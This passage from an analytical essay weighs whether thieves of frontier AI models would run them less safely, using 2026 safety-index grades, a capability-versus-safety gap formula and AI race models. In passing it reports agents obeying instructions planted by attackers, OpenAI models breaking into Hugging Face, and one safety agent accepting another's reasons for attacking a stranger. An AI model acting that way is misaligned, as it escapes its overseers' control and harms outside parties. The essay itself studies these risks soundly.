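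A later report on agents from China's AI standards body deals mostly with everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. By September 2026 the newsletter had reported that the country's AI regulator flagged loss of control as a risk. A Chinese state programme would therefore probably start with some official backing for control measures, but it is unknown whether its staff could make them work.

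### What the grades measure

Outsiders can't inspect a thief's safety practice, but they can compare developers, including some of those accused of distillation. The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts, including a Beijing professor, graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The last column shows which companies the American agencies named in their September advisory on distillation.

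| Company | Overall score and grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Named as a distiller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | No |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | Yes |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | Yes |
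| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

The three named companies average 0.74, far below Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the agencies say they copied. This supports the usual assumption. Thieves go after the strongest models, and at present the companies with the strongest models also have the best grades, so the technology moves from more careful developers to less careful ones. That is a fact about 2026 and not about theft. xAI and Mistral average 0.49, and if someone stole from xAI and passed the files to Z.ai, the recipient would have slightly the better grade. (Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, the other three companies in the advisory, are not in the index.)

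The gap also depends heavily on what the reviewers were grading. "Current harms" draws heavily on how models score on safety tests that anyone can run, and Z.ai and Alibaba come one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. "Risk assessment" includes testing for dangerous skills, outside review and rewards for people who report flaws, and all three Chinese companies fail it. The reviewers could mostly grade only what companies disclosed, so a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing would get the same F as one that doesn't test. The Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that its method may undervalue safety culture, the part of safety practice most relevant here.

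The Institute is not neutral, since it campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. This gives it a reason to mark everyone harshly, and it did, but I don't think that explains the ranking. Özcan and colleagues found similarly wide disparities a year earlier, and complained that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

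Concordia AI avoids part of the disclosure problem by running its own tests on the models of 15 developers. It measures the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises its first results, for the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed at low risk throughout. The risk scores of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose sharply and later fell, while the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok models rose.

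A rise and then a fall would be expected if developers' capability ran ahead of their safeguards for a while and the safeguards then caught up. If the same happened after a theft, the thief's wider gap might last for a model generation or two. But some kinds of risk may not fall. In the title of its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI said that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold. Misuse safeguards are mostly refusals and filters, which a competent company can add when it decides to, but keeping control of a capable agent takes judgement that no company has fully worked out.

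### Why a low score has no single cause

These comparisons cannot show whether a company is unable or unwilling to make its models safe, though some of the failures give a hint. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reported in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions, such as ones planted by an attacker to divert the agent from its user's task. A developer gains nothing when a stranger takes over its agent, so this failure suggests a lack of skill, time or interest rather than a deliberate choice. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but other laboratories can repeat this kind of test on published weights.

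If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek used Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek made some effort to teach its models what not to discuss. Staff who can train a model to avoid one subject can train it to avoid another, so when DeepSeek's models help with something dangerous, the most likely reason is that nobody made preventing it a priority.

Some Chinese developers may do less safety work than they could because nobody has required more. Özcan and colleagues describe China's 2023 rules on generative AI as concerned mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with the unexpected abilities of advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute thought that Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative, and called complete deference to the government a form of passivity. Such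 a company does what its regulator requires and is neither unable nor exactly unwilling to do more, so the quickest remedy is for the regulator to require more.

Low scores also can't simply be blamed on distillation, since a developer can evidently score poorly without it. Mistral has the lowest grade in the index, and the agencies did not name it as a distiller. If a company accused of copying Claude releases a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests than Claude does, there are several possible explanations. The company may have discarded the refusals from the answers it collected. Its own safety training may be weak, and would have been equally weak if it had never queried Claude. It may also have judged that users dislike refusals, as many do. Outsiders can't separate these causes, for the same reason that they can't measure how much distillation helps.

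### The originators' own practice

Whether the thief's safety practice would be worse also depends on how good the original developer's is. On 3 October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

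Robinson argued that OpenAI's culture was broken, not that it lacked a rule. OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails. Robinson objected that this method by its nature "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account, adds that he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

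The reply does not really answer Robinson's complaint, which was that improving things after each failure is the wrong method. OpenAI could fairly have pointed out that it halted training of its most capable models after the incident of 20 September, which a company with no safety culture would not have done. Robinson and OpenAI could both be right, since an organisation may stop work after an alarm and still rush its work between alarms.

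If Robinson is right, a thief loses less by leaving OpenAI's safety practice behind than one would think from reading its documents. He also gives premise 2 some unexpected support. He wrote the safety reports and thinks they leave out what matters most, so a thief who copied all twelve would have only the part he considers insufficient.

Robinson wrote in the essay that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees, which bears on how long safety practice lasts even without theft. Habits that depend on people who have seen earlier failures can't be very well established in a company with such short tenures, whereas hospitals and weapons laboratories can usually find someone who remembers the last accident.

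Robinson's is one person's account, but the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came near agreed danger thresholds, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer observed that developers in general no longer feel bound to apply their rules strictly when rivals do not apply similar ones.

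Conditions of this kind give theft a second effect, which the numbered argument leaves out. If a rival steals a strong model and runs it with few safeguards, the originator has a close, careless competitor, and its own rules then allow it to relax its safeguards. The theft widens the gap between the thief's capability and its safety practice, and it may widen the originator's gap too. Nobody has documented a case, and a company could also respond to a theft by becoming more careful, at least about security. Either way, the originator's practice can change after the theft, so it is not a fixed standard for judging the thief's.

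A company's safety practice can be poor by an absolute standard and still be much better than that of whoever steals its technology. Robinson thought OpenAI took less care than its systems require, but did not suggest that a thief would take more. The Institute's reviewers gave no company better than a C+, but still rated Anthropic and OpenAI clearly ahead of the others.

### A company, a state and a criminal group

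The assumption that a thief's safety practice would be worse is true of rival companies at present, but only moderately so. The companies accused of distillation do worse on safety than the companies they are said to copy, though the gap is narrower in tests than on paper. They can add refusals and filters, as Moonshot's treatment of hacking data suggests, and they have customers and regulators who can push them to. Keeping control of capable agents is a harder problem for them, as it is for the original developers, who have more experience with it. Distillation also gives them a smaller jump in capability than stolen weights would, so they have less catching up to do on safety. Common tests and stricter rules in their home countries would do more good than treating every such company as reckless, though neither helps once a company has published its weights.

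A state programme that steals weights would want to control who uses the model and to have it follow orders, and it might guard access better than a start-up does. But it would be unwilling to keep safeguards that got in the way of its own operations, and it would probably also be unable to tell when the model's good behaviour was an accident of the test. Secrecy would cut it off from the outside testers who could help. Lee reports that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. That is the right sort of remedy for a state that lacks the ability to make its models safe, but a government would have to admit what it was running before it could ask for advice, which would be awkward if it had stolen the model.

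The assumption that a thief's safety practice would be worse is safest for a criminal group. Such a group has no regulator, no reputation to protect and no interest in making a model refuse harmful requests, so it would not adopt good safety methods even if they were published. The only remedies are to stop the theft or to limit what the group can do with what it steals. Yet a criminal group also gains the least from stealing. It would struggle to run a frontier model at any scale, and it can already download a published model and remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best published models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so for most criminals a theft would provide a capability only some months before they could get it for free.

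## Comparing kinds of theft with a simple model

We can use a short formula to track how much capability and safety practice a theft moves. Let *K* be the capability of the strongest AI system a company or state can run, and let *S* be the highest capability its safety practice can handle, on the same scale. The safety gap is *K* − *S*. A negative gap means the company or state could safely run a stronger system than it has.

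The originator starts with a lead over the thief in *K* and, usually, a lead in *S*. A theft carries over a share *a* of the lead in capability and a share *b* of the lead in safety practice. A share of 0 means that the thief gains nothing, and a share of 1 means that the thief draws level. The thief's gap then grows by

*a* × (lead in *K*) − *b* × (lead in *S*)

The share *b* covers only safety practice that the thief uses. A stolen monitoring program that nobody switches on does not increase *b*.

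### Five transfers side by side

Suppose the originator has a *K* of 10 and an *S* of 9, while the thief has a *K* of 6 and an *S* of 5. Both start with a gap of 1, and the originator leads by 4 points on both measures. These numbers and the shares in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured capability and safety practice on a common scale.

| What reaches the thief | *a* | *b* | Thief's *K* | Thief's *S* | Thief's gap |
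|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Weights, code and documents | 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Insights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Outputs, through distillation | 0.3 | 0.05 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Hired staff | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |

Weights get the full share of capability because nearly everything a company's best model can do is in the file. The 0.2 for safety stands for trained behaviour such as refusals, and it is probably too high, since the thief can train that behaviour away. The second row describes a thief who takes everything and also wants the safety practice. Four of the seven safety layers at an AI developer are wholly or largely in files, but using them requires staff and spare chips, so 0.6 is close to the highest safety share that such a thief could expect.

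Stolen insights transfer less capability than stolen model weights because the thief still has to train a model. They also transfer a little safety, since some techniques, such as RLHF, improve both capability and safety. Distillation transfers only the skills that the distiller's questions cover, and the distiller has good reason to discard the original model's refusals. Hired engineers also bring less capability than stolen weights, but they bring their working habits, including any safety practices.

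The ranking of the kinds of theft is more robust than the exact numbers. When the two leads are equal, as they are here, the gap grows by 4 × (*a* − *b*), so only the difference between the shares matters. If insights carried 0.7 of the capability and 0.3 of the safety practice, the gap would still be 2.6.

The shares also depend on the thief. By Glitz and Meyersson's estimates, the East German industries closest to the West gained about twelve times as much from stolen information as those furthest behind. A group with no engineers might get almost nothing from an insight but nearly everything from weights, if it could find the chips to run them. Stolen weights widen the gap more when the thief starts further behind. A thief starting from a *K* of 3 and an *S* of 2 would end up with a gap of 6.6 after stealing the weights.

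*K* here means what the holder can run today. If it meant the ability to build the next model, weights would have a much smaller share and insights would probably have the largest.

### When the gap widens

Even if theft moved safety practice as well as it moves capability, the thief's gap could still widen. When the two shares are equal, the thief's gap grows by that share of the difference between the originator's gap and the thief's. If the originator's *S* were 7 instead of 9, its own gap would be 3. A thief who hired its staff, with both shares at 0.4, would reach a *K* of 7.6 and an *S* of 5.8, and its gap would grow from 1 to 1.8. The gap would grow because the thief had copied a company that had outrun its own safety practice, which is how David Robinson described OpenAI when he resigned.

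Now suppose that the originator has no lead in safety practice, with a *K* of 10 and an *S* of 5. Stealing its weights takes the thief's gap from 1 to 5, whatever the value of *b*, because the lead that *b* multiplies is zero. So the gap opens because of the jump in capability, not because safety practice is tacit. Better safety practice could only have offset the jump. In the main example, the stolen weights raise the thief's *K* by 4 points and its *S* by 0.8. Premise 2 explains why the other 3.2 points of safety practice did not transfer.

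Hiring can even narrow the gap if safety staff move too. The gap narrows whenever *b* × (lead in *S*) is larger than *a* × (lead in *K*). If the thief in the main example hired mostly testers and incident responders, with an *a* of 0.3 and a *b* of 0.5, it would reach a *K* of 7.2 and an *S* of 7, and its gap would fall from 1 to 0.2.

### What a theft does to the race

The gap formula covers only the thief's behavior, but a theft may also change how carefully the originator behaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard explanation. In its model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise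 causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just under *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking does not pay as long as

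*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, which rises in proportion to its lead up to a maximum of 1.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, no knowledge passes between teams, but theft is easy to add. If a thief closes a share *a* of the lead Δ, the originator keeps a lead of (1 − *a*)Δ. With enmity at its maximum of 1 and a lead of 0.8, the originator's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. Stealing insights, with *a* at 0.5, halves the lead and raises the chance of disaster to 60 per cent. Stealing weights eliminates the lead, and the originator takes no precautions. That last result is extreme because the highest score always wins in this model, however small the margin.

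This calculation does not use the share *b*. Armstrong and colleagues assume that any team can be safe if it accepts the delay, which is nearly the opposite of premise 2. Even a thief who inherited all the originator's safety skill would make the race more dangerous, because the originator would have less time to use its own.

The philosopher Bostrom makes the same point in more practical terms in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Suppose a developer needs six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of the system works. A sixteen-month lead covers that. If a theft closes three-quarters of the lead, only four months remain, and a less careful rival will overtake the developer if it stops to finish the controls. Bostrom was writing about openness, but a theft is much like openness towards one recipient, without the owner's consent.

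A thief who reads the originator's files also learns how far behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that such knowledge tends to make the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and a *μ* of 2, their formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both teams know both. A theft that brings a new competitor into the race also adds to the danger. When no team knows any capabilities, a third team raises the risk from zero to 33 per cent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, presents a more recent model in which splitting an industry among more developers also shifts its resources towards speed.

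Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up but allowed for luck. A better score makes winning more likely but not certain, and a number they call decisiveness sets how much more likely. A team that is 0.4 ahead wins 69 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 2 and 92 per cent at 6. This changes the result about information. In an example with high enmity, open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, open knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far behind stop taking risks to win.

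Their historical case is the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force believed it was well behind, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A spy who had counted the Soviet missiles earlier might have calmed the race. A spy who steals technology instead narrows the gap, which moves the race towards the case in which it is dangerous for the rivals to know the gap's size.

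Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that capability is fixed. They leave espionage to later research, although they say that open knowledge describes a world where espionage has made secrecy impossible. Their most useful addition for theft is a race in which the loser can also cause a disaster. In the simplest race only the winner can, but someone with stolen weights can cause one without winning. When the loser's precautions matter too, both sides take fewer of them, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care.

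Catching up can also make a laggard safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard takes safety risks to try to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found some experimental support for this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5, which paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe step more often after their opponent had done so, and less often when they were ahead.

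This evidence is weak. Both of the experimenters' preregistered hypotheses failed, and they found these patterns afterwards. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But the results give a reason to doubt that a tie is always the worst case, as it is in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A thief who has caught up has less reason to take risks, while the originator may have more reason to because a careless rival is now level with it.

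### Remedies as changes in the shares

Better security is the obvious way to lower *a*. For weights, it mostly lowers the chance of theft, since a thief usually gets the whole file or nothing. If stronger defences cut the yearly chance from 20 to 5 per cent, the expected growth in the thief's gap would fall from 0.64 points a year to 0.16. For insights, security can reduce the share itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments, so that a planted employee sees only one part.

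The main difficulty is the burden this puts on the originator. At the highest level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from several. Staff would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. The experts they consulted agreed on the need for this protection and on its drawbacks, but disagreed over whether it was worth it. There is a further problem between states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American project to build superintelligence faces a dilemma. If espionage works, rivals keep pace, and if it fails, they may use military force to stop the project.

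Developers can also build safety into the weights, so that a thief can't take the capability without it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, and similar safety training, raises *b* only until the thief removes it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, but it lowers *a* for the filtered skills, and developers won't filter out skills they sell. Encrypting the weights outside approved chips, the closest equivalent to the code locks on nuclear weapons, would push *a* towards zero unless an intruder got an unencrypted copy.

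Turning safety work into tools raises *b* more lastingly, because tools are files. If AI agents ran the tests, read the logs and judged the results, much of the judgement that now stays behind with the staff would be in weights, which a thief could take. The thief would still have to choose to run the agents and act on what they find. A bigger problem is that the agents' judgement may be poor. Bostrom points out that AI systems built from one template may all have the same flaw in their controls. A safety agent based on Mythos 5 might accept another Mythos 5 agent's reasons for attacking a stranger, and the thief would have nobody there to notice the mistake.

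Sharing safety methods openly, or directly with rivals, raises the thief's *S* before any theft. If the originator in the main example had shared half its lead in safety practice, the thief would have started with an *S* of 7. Stealing the weights would then have left it with a gap of 2.6 instead of 4.2. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Meeting that condition is the main difficulty, since a technique such as RLHF also makes AI models more useful.

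Sharing can also backfire when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies. Stafford and colleagues found that making those technologies safer can tempt competitors to deploy them, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Competition law is also an obstacle, though a smaller one, because rivals who pool research can look as if they are colluding. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that AI companies should work together on safety anyway, because coordination can reduce risk more than separate efforts.

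A leader could also share some discoveries with a laggard that agrees to give up another kind of technology. Stafford and Trager analyse this kind of pact in *The IAEA Solution*. It can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the prize for leading is large, it prevents a race only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard. Theft makes the pact harder to agree on, because a laggard who can steal the discoveries has less reason to give up a technology for them.

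Of these remedies, only moving safety staff easily makes *b* larger than *a*. But unlike copying files, hiring staff takes them away from the originator. If the thief hired enough testers to lower the originator's *S* from 9 to 8.5, the originator's gap would grow from 1 to 1.5. Safety engineers also know a lot about building AI models, so they would bring some capability with them. And they are unlikely to want to work for a state programme that secretly runs a stolen model, or to be allowed to.

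### What the formula leaves out

Putting *K* and *S* on one scale hides differences between skills. A thief might know how to handle a stolen model's skill at writing essays but not its skill at hacking, so an average gap of 2 could include a gap of 6 in hacking, where it matters more. The same gap can also mean different things at different levels of capability. In the table, the thief who takes weights, code and documents and the thief who takes only insights both have a gap of 2.6, but one of them is running a stronger system.

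The formula also describes the gap at a single moment, while real gaps change over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes time in its model. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, while a safety threshold rises steadily. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits depends on how far the stronger company is above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the risk immediately, because a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

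The same reasoning shows how a theft of weights might add to the risk of disaster over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each point of gap adds 0.05 a year to the rate of disaster, and that the thief's safety practice improves by one point a year while its capability stands still. The thief would need 3.2 years to get from a gap of 4.2 back to its original gap of 1. Its average gap over that time would be 2.6, so the total risk would be 0.05 × 2.6 × 3.2, or about 0.42, which means a 34 per cent chance of disaster. Without the theft, the thief would have closed its original gap of 1 within a year, with about a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The risk after a theft would be higher still if the thief kept developing the stolen model.

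Fudenberg and Koh use one safety threshold for both companies, which treats safety practice as shared. In their model, a thief who catches up with the leader adds no direct risk, because the strongest system is no stronger than before. That would be right if safety practice were mainly published research, but it is wrong to the extent that premise 2 is true. They also find that companies can hold each other to a safe pace when the risk is high enough, but that hidden capabilities make this harder, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A secretly stolen model is one such hidden capability. They assume that a hidden model causes no risk until its owner deploys it, which is too optimistic, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that broke into Hugging Face.

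Finally, the formula ignores intent. A government laboratory that can't interpret its test results and a gang that wants help with malware could have the same *K*, *S* and gap, but experienced testers would make only the laboratory safer.
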